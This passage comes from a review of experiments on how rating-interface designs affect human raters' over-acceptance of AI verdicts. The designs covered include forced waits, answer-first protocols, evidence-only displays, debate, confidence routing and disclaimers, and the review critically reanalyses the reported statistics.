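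Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready these were to use. Some then answered an "assumptions" question, which asked what the AI must have assumed when it chose a particular step. They could pick from multiple-choice answers or write their own. Others answered a "what if" question, which asked them to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated readiness again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted errors.

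In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the group that answered the assumptions question had the lowest over-acceptance rate, but it differed significantly only from the "what if" group, which had the highest. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the main comparison does not show that either question was better than no question. The researchers nonetheless conclude that the assumptions question reduced over-acceptance most effectively.

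The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The 45 people in the assumptions group made 135 judgments of faulty plans in total, but about 170 were needed to detect a fall in over-acceptance from 50% to 35%.

A second analysis conflicts with the raw figures, which makes the result harder to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for the task and for differences between participants. In that model, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback, although its raw accuracy was the highest of the four groups. The model also showed participants being more accurate on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw figures showed them being less accurate. Both contradictions would disappear if the analysis had accidentally swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate answers, and the assumptions question would then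 appear to help.

A changed answer is also a poor measure of success. In the raw results, people who answered the assumptions question revised their readiness ratings significantly more often than the control group, but that difference disappeared after the same kind of adjustment. A revision can also make a rating worse. Participants' opinions of the questions were a poor measure too. They rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-acceptance.

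### Reading, highlighting and writing first

Some forcing functions direct the rater to a source document. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, asked 34 employees of a large company to prepare answers to questions about workplace policies. Each person completed eight tasks, each with a reference document and a suggested answer. The suggestions came from the older language model Flan-T5 or a version of it trained further for this kind of work. Four of the eight suggestions were hallucinations, meaning plausible answers that the document did not support.

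The researchers assigned each participant to one of three steps, which appeared in half of that person's tasks:

- **Read First** showed the document before the rest of the task.
- **Highlight** coloured the sentences in the document that most resembled the AI's answer.
- **Formulate** made participants write their own answer before seeing the AI's.

Hallucinations lowered the quality of the final answers from 5.77 to 4.34 on a six-question checklist, and none of the steps significantly reduced this harm. But the experiment had little chance of detecting a reduction in over-acceptance, because participants were already rejecting most of the bad answers and only 136 tasks contained hallucinations. Participants used the AI's text in about 92% of tasks when it was right and 13% when it was a hallucination.

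The Highlight step could also make raters who trusted it more confident in a wrong suggestion. A wrong answer may borrow language from a passage that does not answer the question, and a tool that searches for similar wording will highlight that passage. One participant complained that the highlights almost always missed the part of the document containing the answer.

Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, cite this study for the claim that forcing functions may make automation bias worse, but the study's evidence for this is not strong. In tasks without their assigned step, participants in the Formulate group used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the Highlight group. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people tired of writing their own answers and relied on the AI when they no longer had to write them. But the difference was not significant (p = 0.09)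 and came from groups of about 11 people. Also, half of the AI's answers were correct, so using more of them was not necessarily over-acceptance.

Some participants also combined right and wrong answers. In response to a question about booking a hotel for a personal trip, one participant's final answer allowed the employee to use the corporate credit card, then told them to book with a personal card. Another participant, in the Formulate group, first wrote that they did not have the information requested, then replaced this with a reworded version of the AI's hallucination. These cases show that raters can over-accept even after a forcing step, but the researchers do not report whether mixing was more common with the steps than without.

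### Choosing the settings

The experiments do not establish how long a wait should be. Buçinca and colleagues tested only 30 seconds, on a task that required looking at one photograph. The documents in Ashktorab and colleagues' study averaged 555 words, which would take most people about two minutes to read. A sensible starting point is the time unassisted raters need to answer the same kind of item. If the verdict appears much sooner, many raters will not yet have a view of their own. The designer can then test a shorter and a longer wait in separate groups. Unpredictable delays tend to frustrate people, so the wait should probably stay constant within a batch of similar items.

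What raters can do during the wait may matter more than how long it lasts. The item and any source document should be visible so that raters can use the time. In the policy study, one participant liked Read First because it gave them time to pause and read, while another found it repetitive because the document appeared again on the next page. Designers must also decide whether raters may submit an answer before the verdict appears. Allowing this saves time for raters who are already sure, but they will miss the model's correct verdicts as well as its wrong ones.

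A forcing step doesn't have to appear on every item. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using it where it is likely to improve the decision substantially, and Ashktorab and colleagues suggest showing it when the AI is not highly confident. Neither team tested selective use. If raters relax when the step disappears, over-acceptance could increase on items without it, so the designer should measure over-acceptance there too. Frequent checks also risk alert fatigue, which Chappidi and colleagues point to among physicians, who can become less responsive to warnings when they see too many.

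A check should be worded to direct the rater to evidence that could show the verdict is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues say the 2021 meal experiment tested asking people why an AI suggestion might be wrong, but none of its three designs included that question. The question might help, but it also encourages raters to find fault with correct verdicts. A neutral question avoids this. If the assistant has quoted a page about the wrong bridge, "Are you sure?" gives the rater nothing new to look at, whereas "Is the quoted page about the same bridge?" directs them to the mistake. For other items, an interface could ask whether the source and the claim refer to the same thing. This question also has a checkable answer, unlike the questions about AI-written plans, so the designer can see whether raters are reading the source or clicking through.

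## Requiring raters to answer first

An answer-first interface makes raters record their own view before the model's verdict appears. A delay gives them time to form that view but doesn't show whether they did. The meal experiment included an answer-first design but pooled its results with those of two other designs, so other studies better show the effect of answering first alone.

### The protocol

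1. The interface shows the item and any source documents, without the model's output.
2. The rater chooses an answer and says how confident they are in it.
3. The interface locks the answer, so the rater can't go back and match it to the verdict.
4. The model's verdict appears beside the rater's answer.
5. The rater keeps the answer or changes it.
6. The system stores both answers and the confidence rating.

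In the bridge example, a rater finds nothing to support the 1932 date and marks the sentence inaccurate. When the assistant's rating of "accurate" appears, the rater can check specifically whether the quoted page supports the date.

The confidence rating separates guesses from considered answers. A rater who drops a guess after seeing the model's verdict may be using it sensibly, but giving up a confident and correct answer is a clearer sign of over-acceptance.

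The answer form should start blank. If "no" is already selected, a rater can submit a first answer without making a decision. A rater can still enter a placeholder in a blank form.

### Why it might work

The rater makes the first judgment before seeing the model's verdict, so the verdict cannot anchor it. Accepting the verdict is normally the easiest option, but once raters have answered, it is easier to keep their own answer.

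A visible disagreement may also prompt raters to reconsider. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) bases this idea on Gordon Pennycook and colleagues' three-stage account of reasoning, in which people first produce quick, intuitive answers, then check them for conflicts, and think slowly only if they notice one. Slow thinking may lead them to set the first answer aside and consider alternatives, or to look for reasons it was right. A rater who only defends the first answer will reject the model's correct verdicts as well as its wrong ones. Answering first could therefore weaken the model's influence without making raters any better at judging its verdicts.

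### What the two answers reveal

The first answer is a label that the current verdict could not have affected. Comparing it with the final answer also shows how far the rater moved. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, used this formula for numerical predictions:

influence = (final answer − first answer) / (model's answer − first answer)

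Suppose a rater puts the chance that a sentence is accurate at 30%, the model puts it at 80%, and the rater moves to 40%. The rater has moved 10 of the 50 points toward the model's answer, so the influence is 0.2. A value of 0 means the rater ignored the model, and 1 means the rater adopted its answer. Green and Chen left out cases where the two starting answers were less than five percentage points apart, since dividing by a tiny difference gives unreliable values.

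When raters choose labels instead of numbers, the simplest measure of reliance is how often they switch to the model's label after first choosing a different one. If the designer knows the correct answers, they can use the same records to calculate the two ratios Schemmer and colleagues proposed, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Bo and colleagues collected a first answer in every version of their interface, so their results can't show whether answering first helps.

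Some raters would change their answers on a second look even without the model. To measure this, a designer can ask a separate group to reconsider their answers without seeing the model's verdict. Subtracting the share of answers this group changes from the share changed by raters who saw the verdict gives a better estimate of the model's effect.

### Does it improve accuracy?

Green and Chen tested answer-first on two prediction tasks with participants from Mechanical Turk. One task had 1,156 people estimate the chance that a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or miss a court date. The other had 732 people estimate the chance that a borrower would default on a loan. Each person judged 40 real cases, and more accurate predictions earned a larger bonus. Green and Chen also trained a statistical model on past cases. Some participants never saw the model's predictions, some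 saw them immediately, some made their own prediction first, and the rest used one of three other designs.

The answer-first group was the most accurate in both tasks, but *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes the improvement as marginal. The higher accuracy also does not show that people accepted fewer wrong predictions. In the defendant task, the AI scored 0.803 on a scale where 1 is perfect and participants averaged 0.768, so following the AI more closely could also have raised their accuracy. Green and Chen also found that participants did not adjust their reliance to the AI's performance in any condition.

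Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) ran an experiment with a similar task, in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. They detected no difference between people who predicted first and people who saw the AI's prediction immediately. But *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalyzes the same data and finds that people who predicted first came closer to the appropriate level of reliance. The benefit seems small enough that detecting it depends on how researchers measure it.

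### A test with radiologists

*Who Goes First?* is a more useful comparison for skilled rating work. In its experiment, 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked 33 possible findings as present or absent in every image. An AI diagnostic tool, which the company was considering for use, flagged the findings it rated as likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags immediately, and eight saw them after recording their own answers.

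The researchers treated the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer. The accuracy and error figures below cover only the findings on which they expected experts to disagree least.

| | Flags shown immediately | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a flagged finding as present, all findings | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
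| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accepted a false flag | 41% | 36% |
| Missed a correctly flagged finding | 11% | 8% |
| Reported a finding the AI had correctly left unflagged | 4% | 6% |

Answering first lowered radiologists' agreement with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. When it was right, agreement fell because radiologists who answered first more often reported problems that were not there and that the AI had not flagged. They missed slightly fewer of the problems that the AI correctly flagged.

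The break-even accuracy from these results is 4 / (4 + 2), or about 0.67. The AI was right on 94% of all findings. If it was equally accurate on this subset, answering first would have lowered total accuracy by about 1.6 points. But the estimates are very uncertain with so few radiologists, and the standard error for the 66% figure is 4 points. Total accuracy is also a weak measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who marked everything absent would have scored about 93%.

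Comparing borderline cases gives clearer evidence of anchoring. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so findings just above and just below that line should be fairly similar. Radiologists who saw the flags immediately reported 20% of the findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%. Part of this smaller jump probably reflects real differences between the findings, because these radiologists rarely changed an answer after seeing a flag.

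Answering first did not measurably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although times varied so much between individuals that the experiment could have missed a difference. The radiologists who answered first called the AI helpful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, but it grew from less than 10 percentage points over the first five images to about 30 over the last five. A short pilot might not show how raters will feel about the design after a long batch.

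The radiologists could also ask for a colleague's opinion. When they had reported something the AI had not flagged, those who saw the flags from the start asked for one 11% of the time, while those who had answered first did so 6% of the time. A designer who adopts answer-first should therefore send important disagreements for review automatically.

### When the advice is always right

*Thinking Twice* is one of the few studies to test an answer-first requirement with a language model. Hussein Keke and colleagues gave 130 Prolific participants in the UK two puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. One was the bat-and-ball problem, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

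Participants chose from five answers to each puzzle. Without help, they were right 33% of the time. A second group could get help from ChatGPT immediately by clicking any of three prepared prompts, and was right 49% of the time. The answer-first group had the same prompts after a first attempt, which was optional but which almost nobody skipped. Their final answers were right 67% of the time.

Among participants who had to try the puzzle before getting help, only 38% of first answers were right, close to the 33% for people without help. Most of the gain came later, when they used an average of 1.33 prompts each, about twice as many as the group with immediate help. Trying the puzzle first may have shown them that they needed help.

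This experiment doesn't measure over-acceptance because ChatGPT's responses were always correct. A participant who copied them without thinking would have scored 100%. The result also depends on people choosing whether to ask for help. In most rating interfaces the verdict appears automatically, so answering first can't increase the number of verdicts that raters see.

### Answer-first in rating projects

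In *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) had raters answer first on a task much closer to ordinary rating. Five raters scored 100 chatbot responses from 1 to 5, with only the earlier conversation for context. They then saw a list of the problems GPT-4 had found in each response, but not GPT-4's score, and could change their own scores.

The correlation between the raters' average score and GPT-4's rose from 0.73 to 0.82. Agreement among the raters also rose, from a correlation of 0.75 to 0.86. They changed scores only where GPT-4 had listed a problem, and mostly downward, which is to be expected because a list of faults gives raters reasons only to lower a score.

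Mendonça and colleagues suggest that such lists could help raters notice problems they would otherwise miss. But the project had no independent correct scores, so the change could be an improvement, over-acceptance or some of each. In a separate check of 200 examples, raters judged GPT-4's findings correct 86% of the time on average, which would leave about one in seven wrong. The true share of correct findings may be lower, because raters had the findings in view while judging them.

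This shows that the model can still influence a rater's final score even when the rater answers first. The initial score comes before that influence, so studies of how well GPT-4 matches human judgment should report the correlation of 0.73, not 0.82.

In *WhoSaidIt*, a Duolingo project, one trained rater per language first labelled short texts for what they implied about the speaker, such as age group or diet, without seeing any model output. A senior expert then audited a random selection and reviewed some of the items where the model and the rater disagreed. If a case remained unclear, the rater's label stood.

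The random audits can catch errors that the rater and the model share, which a review of disagreements alone would miss. The team did not compare answer-first with any other order of work, so the project shows that it is practical on a large dataset, but not that it produced better labels. The texts were also very short, often a single sentence, so a first judgment took little work.

### Attachment to the first answer

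The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They revised about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues suggest several reasons people resist changing a decision, including the effort already spent on it and a tendency to favour evidence that supports it. They also cite research in which people felt more regret after reversing a decision, even when the reversal led to a better result.

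A much larger analysis, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), found the same reluctance. It combined ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People whose own judgment conflicted with correct AI advice adopted the advice only 34% of the time, while those who had the correct answer kept it 80% of the time when the advice was wrong.

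These figures do not prove that recording an answer causes the reluctance, since people may trust their own judgment over an AI's even when they have not written it down. The radiology experiment compared the two designs directly, and when the AI's advice was correct, people who answered first were only 2 points less accurate. Many who ignored good advice after answering would probably have ignored it anyway.

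Designers can at least avoid making the attachment worse. Changing an answer should take no more clicks than keeping it, and revisions should not count as mistakes in a rater's quality score. The label on the button may matter too, since "first impression" sounds easier to revise than "your decision". None of the experiments above tested these details.

### Items the rater cannot solve

If a rater has no idea of the answer, an answer-first form collects a guess. With two labels, the guess will match a wrong model verdict about half the time. When it does, the match looks like independent confirmation, and the rater has less reason to check the verdict.

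Skilled raters face a milder version of this problem because people and models often make mistakes on the same items. Berger and colleagues took cases where one person had disagreed with a wrong AI answer and checked what a second person had answered without seeing the AI's output. The second person was right only 47% of the time. Answering first relies on disagreement to prompt a second look, so it can't help when the rater has independently made the same mistake as the model.

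The form should offer "cannot tell" as a first answer. Raters who choose it should then see the model's evidence or pass the item to someone with the right knowledge. If "cannot tell" is common in a batch, raters' accuracy without the model's help is probably low, and requiring a first answer will add time but little information.

### Long outputs

A radiologist has to look at the X-ray whether or not the interface requires a first answer. But when a rater checks a long report or a large piece of code, the model's suggestions may be the main thing that makes the job manageable, and answering first means doing the whole job without them.

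Suppose a report contains 40 factual claims, and checking each one takes three minutes without help or one minute with the assistant's quotations. Checking all of them with the quotations takes 40 minutes. Requiring the rater to also give an unassisted answer adds two hours if it applies to every claim, but only 15 minutes if it applies to five randomly chosen claims.

An overall score takes less time than a full answer, but it is a poor substitute. Someone who skims the report and gives it four out of five has recorded an impression without checking any claims. It would be more informative to have the rater list any errors they notice within a time limit before seeing the model's list. The rater can then check each extra item on the model's list, while the system keeps a record of what the rater found alone. This resembles the Soda-Eval procedure, but the responses there were single turns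 in short dialogues, so its results may not apply to a long report.

### Choosing a version

A designer who mainly wants to measure over-acceptance can require raters to answer first on only a random sample of items. In the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, people and AI disagreed on about a third of cases. At that rate, a 10% sample of 5,000 items would produce about 167 disagreements, enough for a rough estimate of how often raters change their answer to match the AI's. The other 4,500 items would have no protection, because raters would still see the AI's verdict immediately.

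To protect more of the work, the designer can also require raters to answer first on items where mistakes would be serious, or select items by the model's confidence, which Fogliato and colleagues suggest but did not test. If items are selected by confidence, raters may learn that a hidden verdict is a doubtful one. Estimates from items selected in either way will not describe the rest of the batch, so measurement still requires a small random sample.

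The designer must also decide whether raters may revise their answers after seeing the model's verdict. Berger and colleagues studied an alternative in which the first rater never sees the verdict. If rater and model agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second rater, who also hasn't seen the verdict, breaks the tie. In a simulation that recombined answers people had already given without AI help, this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people AI advice.

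However, this method results in more of the model's mistakes being accepted. Compared with advice, its accuracy was 10.4 points higher when the AI was right and 11.9 points lower when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. On those figures, the advantage would disappear if accepting a wrong verdict were about three times as bad as rejecting a right one. The method also needed a second rater on between 22% and 49% of items, depending on the dataset.

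The choice of second rater, who acts as the tie-breaker, makes a large difference. For people of average ability, the method beat AI advice by 9.7 points when the tie-breaker was a strong performer, but was 3.3 points worse when the tie-breaker was weak. Since most items never reach the tie-breaker, a project can reserve its best raters for that role. The method suits tasks that people can do reasonably well alone. On a set of hotel reviews where unaided people were right only 51.1% of the time, it did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations.

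Whether the rater's first or final answer should become the label depends on what the label is for. Labels used to test a model or measure its agreement with people should be the first answer. For training data or live decisions, the designer can score both answers on items whose correct answers are known, then use whichever has fewer serious mistakes. The dataset should include both answers and identify which one is reported as the label.

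Even first answers may become less independent over time. A rater who has seen the model's verdicts on several hundred items may learn its usual verdicts and begin to apply the same standards. Comparing the first answers such raters give later on with answers from a group that never sees the verdicts would reveal this drift.

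## Showing evidence and holding back the verdict

A designer can show raters only the material the model collected and leave out its verdict altogether, rather than revealing it after a first answer. Raters then get help with the research but have no conclusion to copy. Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that people who receive no recommendation have to consider the options for themselves. Miller also points out that existing designs of this kind give people little help in assessing the alternatives if the information on the screen only explains the machine's own decision.

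### What a display can contain

A fact-checking assistant produces several kinds of output, and the designer can show or hide each one. In an example from Jain and colleagues, the assistant checks whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C.

| Output | What the rater sees |
|---|---|
| Search results | The assistant's queries, such as "recommended daily value of vitamin c", with a link and a short extract for each page found |
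| Evidence | Selected quotes: adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day, and 100 g of raw strawberries contain 58.8 mg |
| Reasoning | Each factual claim in the sentence, with an explanation that cites the quotes |
| Verdict | "Accurate", for each claim and for the whole sentence |
| Confidence | "High (95%)" |

When the interface shows only search results, the rater has to do most of the checking. Showing evidence saves the rater from sorting through the results, but the assistant chooses which quotes to show. Showing the assistant's reasoning often makes its conclusion obvious even without a verdict, and the reasoning can persuade people of something false. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, warns that fluent explanations from language models can make incorrect outputs seem credible.

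Sophie Bridgers, who led the Google DeepMind study with Rishub Jain, said in her talk *Scalable Oversight* that some displays might help raters more than others but might also be more leading. She gave the talk before the results were ready. The experiment tested which parts of the output help raters without misleading them.

### The fact-checking experiment

Jain and colleagues started with 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people.

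The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant was right on 60.5% of them, compared with 87.7% of the full set. The researchers divided Prolific raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without assistance, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and the last saw a debate between two outputs.

Every assisted group received warnings, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings helped. The tutorial said that the assistant was still learning and made mistakes, the box containing its output said the information could be misleading, and any verdict carried the words "could be incorrect".

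The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters where the paper reports it.

| Display | All 280 items | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (calculated) |
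| The same, with reasoning, verdict and confidence | No significant change | 84% | Significantly lower |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The paper gives unassisted accuracy as 67.3% in the text but 69.3% in one figure caption. Only 67.3% is consistent with the separate results for right and wrong verdicts.

Search results with evidence produced the only significant improvement in overall accuracy. Raters who saw them did 8 points better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right. When it was wrong, however, these raters did about 16 points worse than people with no help, and many accepted its mistake despite the warnings.

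A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-acceptance. A verdict alone did not significantly reduce accuracy on these items, but it isn't necessarily safe, because the paper reports only that the p-values for the verdict alone and for the displays without a verdict were all above 0.054.

### When hiding the verdict is worth it

When the AI was wrong, raters were about 19 points more accurate with evidence alone than with the display that included the reasoning and verdict. When it was right, they were about 6.7 points less accurate. The two displays would therefore produce equal rater accuracy if the AI were right about 74% of the time (19 / (19 + 6.7)). The AI's accuracy was well below that on these 280 items. On items where the AI is right 90% of the time, the same gain and loss would make raters more accurate with the verdict.

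The paper's other results fit this estimate. Jain and colleagues note that some of the other displays did better than evidence on items where the AI was more confident, so a general rule against showing verdicts is hard to defend. But on those items the AI alone was also more accurate than the raters, whichever display they used, so if accurate labels are the only goal, it would be better to accept the AI's verdict there.

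The case for showing evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers compared nine displays with the unassisted group, and if none of the displays had an effect, nine independent tests would have about a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result. The overall gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, which would not be significant after a standard correction for nine tests. The difference between evidence and the display with reasoning and a verdict was not significant either. When the researchers repeated the comparison with raters who could earn a bonus, accuracy was higher with evidence (72.4%, up from 68.9%), but this change was also not significant.

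The finding that evidence did no harm when the AI was wrong is also uncertain. With roughly 470 ratings per group on those items, the true effect could be anywhere from about 4 points of harm to 9 points of benefit, even if all the ratings were independent. The result has some outside support, because an earlier fact-checking study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, which the paper cites, also found that showing retrieved passages avoided over-acceptance.

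An assistant can reach a wrong verdict from good evidence. It may have found the right page and misread it, in which case the rater can reach the correct answer from the quote. But if the assistant had quoted a page about the wrong bridge, hiding the verdict would not have removed the misleading information. The researchers sorted items only by whether the verdict was correct, which they acknowledge is a limitation. A designer can check whether misleading evidence is a problem by having experts label the evidence as well as the verdict, then measuring accuracy separately on items with misleading evidence.

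### Showing both sides

The debate display showed raters two complete reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The researchers took many answers from the same model, scored them with a second model trained on people's preferences, and chose the best-scoring one on each side. The debate had one round, so neither report responded to the other.

Debate prevented over-acceptance but also removed the benefit of correct verdicts. Raters who saw a debate were right 64.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw evidence alone. Jain and colleagues suggest that some raters may have ignored the reports, which together were twice as long as the next-longest display. They also note that they had not trained the model to argue both sides.

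Earlier research that the paper reviews found that debate helps when the AI has information the judge lacks, and does little otherwise. These raters could search the web themselves, so the AI had no such advantage. We can infer little from the result about debates over documents that only the models can read, or about models trained to find the flaw in each other's arguments. But it does show that pairing a persuasive wrong argument with one for the other side is not enough to help people choose correctly.

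### Routing items by confidence

Jain and colleagues combined the evidence display with confidence routing, which gives people only the items on which the AI is unsure:

1. The AI fact-checks the sentence 50 times. A program discards badly formatted answers, which leaves about 33 on average.
2. The most common rating becomes the AI's verdict. Its share of the usable answers becomes the confidence score.
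3. If confidence is above 0.62, the AI's verdict becomes the final label and nobody reviews it.
4. If confidence is 0.62 or lower, several people rate the sentence and their most common rating becomes the label. A tie counts as "inaccurate".

For example, if 20 of 33 usable answers are "accurate", confidence is 0.61 and the sentence goes to raters. If 30 are "accurate", confidence is 0.91 and the AI decides.

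Routing can help even when the AI is more accurate than people overall. In this experiment, the AI was right on 87.7% of the full set, compared with 80.6% for majority votes and 75.1% for individual raters. (An appendix lists the majority vote at 84.7%, still below the AI, with no explanation for the difference.) But on the 280 uncertain items, the majority vote of unassisted raters was right on 71.3%, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

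The gain from routing is:

change in total accuracy = share of items routed × (raters' accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

The 280 items were 14.6% of the set, so unassisted raters added 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points, bringing total accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers then collected more ratings with the evidence display, and the accuracy of the majority vote on the uncertain items rose to 84.5%.

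| | 1,638 confident items | 280 uncertain items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | About 92% (calculated) | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Routing to unassisted raters | About 92% | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Routing to raters with evidence | About 92% | 84.5% | 91.3% |

The last row is one of the few examples of people and an AI doing better together than either did alone on a task where the AI started ahead. The result probably overstates how much the evidence contributed. The researchers collected those ratings later and opened the work to everyone who had taken part before, so the raters had more practice than the unassisted group. In the direct comparison, where the groups worked at the same time, evidence improved individual accuracy by 6 points, compared with a 13-point gap between the two majority votes.

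The researchers also chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same items they used to measure the result. A cut-off picked this way tends to look slightly better than it will on new items, although a range of values up to 0.74 beat the AI alone. A project should choose its cut-off on one set of items and measure accuracy on another.

Routing depends on an informative confidence score. Here, accuracy rose steadily with confidence, partly because the score came from repeated answers. Many models output a confidence percentage when prompted, but it may correlate only weakly with their accuracy.

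After routing, most of the remaining mistakes were on items that no rater saw. The AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 confident items, while the raters with evidence were wrong on about 43 of the 280 uncertain ones. Even perfect raters would have raised total accuracy only to about 93.5%. A project that needs higher accuracy has to find some of the AI's confident mistakes. A random audit of the items the AI labels alone would at least show how many there are.

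### Why majority votes need independent mistakes

Majority voting raised accuracy on the uncertain items from 75.1% for individual raters with evidence to 84.5%. If five raters are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 90% of the time. The actual votes, which came from about five raters each, fell short of that, presumably because some sentences were difficult for everyone.

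Showing a verdict gives raters another way to make the same mistake. If the same wrong label and explanation persuade three out of five raters, the majority label will be wrong, but their agreement will make it look reliable. Evidence might also mislead several raters in the same way, but it leaves them more room to disagree. The researchers did not test whether voting helped less when verdicts were visible on the uncertain items, so a designer who plans to use majority labels should measure this.

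### When raters have more practice

In a later wave, Jain and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same pool of raters, who had by then done more fact-checking for this project and others. About 471 people in each of four groups rated the full set of 1,918 sentences.

Individual raters without assistance were now right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences they were right 74.1% of the time, slightly better than raters with evidence had been in the ten-group comparison. Practice is the obvious explanation, but weaker raters may also have been more likely to leave the pool.

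Showing evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy. With routing and majority votes, total accuracy was 90.3% for unassisted raters and 90.5% for those who saw evidence. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain items from 74.1% to 70.0%. It also lowered total accuracy after routing to 88.9%, which removed more than half of routing's gain over the AI alone.

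The change makes sense because the raters were more accurate than the assistant on these items (74.1% against 60.5%). An assistant has fewer correct answers to offer people who are already right more often than it is, and its wrong answers can do more damage. The same display could become useful again if the assistant improved faster than the raters did. This assistant was based on a 2024 model, so the figures don't transfer directly to a newer one.

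The researchers also varied the display by confidence level, for example by showing evidence for the lowest-confidence sentences and a full report for medium-confidence ones. This was no better than using one display throughout, probably because the AI alone still outperformed assisted raters on the higher-confidence items.

Every form of assistance also slowed raters down, and search results alone slowed them most. Raters with evidence completed about 14.8 ratings an hour, or roughly one every four minutes. At that rate, collecting six ratings for each of the 280 uncertain sentences would take around 114 hours. Once raters are as accurate without the evidence as with it, showing it is hard to justify.

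### Disclaimers, highlighting and hints

Bo and colleagues tested smaller changes to the way a language model presents its advice. Their 400 Prolific participants answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Everyone answered once alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers gave participants one of four versions:

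- **Plain advice** gave an answer and an explanation.
- **Disclaimer** added a sentence reminding people to verify the information.
- **Highlighting** coloured the words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability.
- **Hints** removed the answer. For the LSAT questions, the advice argued for an option without stating it. For the jars, it gave every step of the calculation except the last.

The hints resemble a display that shows the model's reasoning and hides its verdict. The table covers cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, a participant who moved more than 1% of the way toward the advice counts as accepting it. An asterisk marks a significant difference from plain advice.

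| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, over-acceptance | 56% | 44% | 38%* | 37%* |
| LSAT, under-acceptance | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Jars, over-acceptance | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57%* |
| Jars, under-acceptance | 9% | 9% | 7% | 33%* |

With highlighting and hints, people rejected more of the bad LSAT advice, but also more of the good. The increases in under-acceptance on that task were not significant, though the experiment was too small to rule them out. On the jars task, hints reduced over-acceptance by 28 points and increased under-acceptance by 24. The pattern was similar when only a move of more than halfway toward the advice counted as acceptance. Over-acceptance fell from 61% to 45% and under-acceptance rose from 20% to 55%, although the paper reports the rise as non-significant.

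None of the three changes significantly improved final accuracy on either task. On the LSAT questions, participants were right 36.0% of the time before the advice and 46.1% after it. If they had always known whether to follow the advice or keep their own answer, they would have reached 62.1%.

The disclaimer did best on the LSAT. The ratio of how often people accepted right advice to how often they accepted wrong advice rose from 1.17 with plain advice to 1.62 with the disclaimer. This was the experiment's only significant improvement in that ratio, and the disclaimer produced no such improvement on the jars. The LSAT result is based on two questions, and the researchers made many comparisons. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that never changes.

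A better ratio doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. On the LSAT, highlighting raised the ratio to 1.35, which was not a significant increase, but its break-even accuracy for advice that people initially disagreed with was only 18 / (18 + 14), about 0.56. For hints, this break-even accuracy was 0.70 on the LSAT and 0.54 on the jars.

### Why caution is not enough

A disclaimer applies equally to right and wrong advice, so it can make people more careful but can't show them where the mistake is. Highlighting low-probability words seems more specific, but a language model may give a word a low probability because several others would have fitted the sentence just as well. A confident false claim may have no highlighted words. A hint contains the same argument as the full advice but leaves the reader to work out the conclusion.

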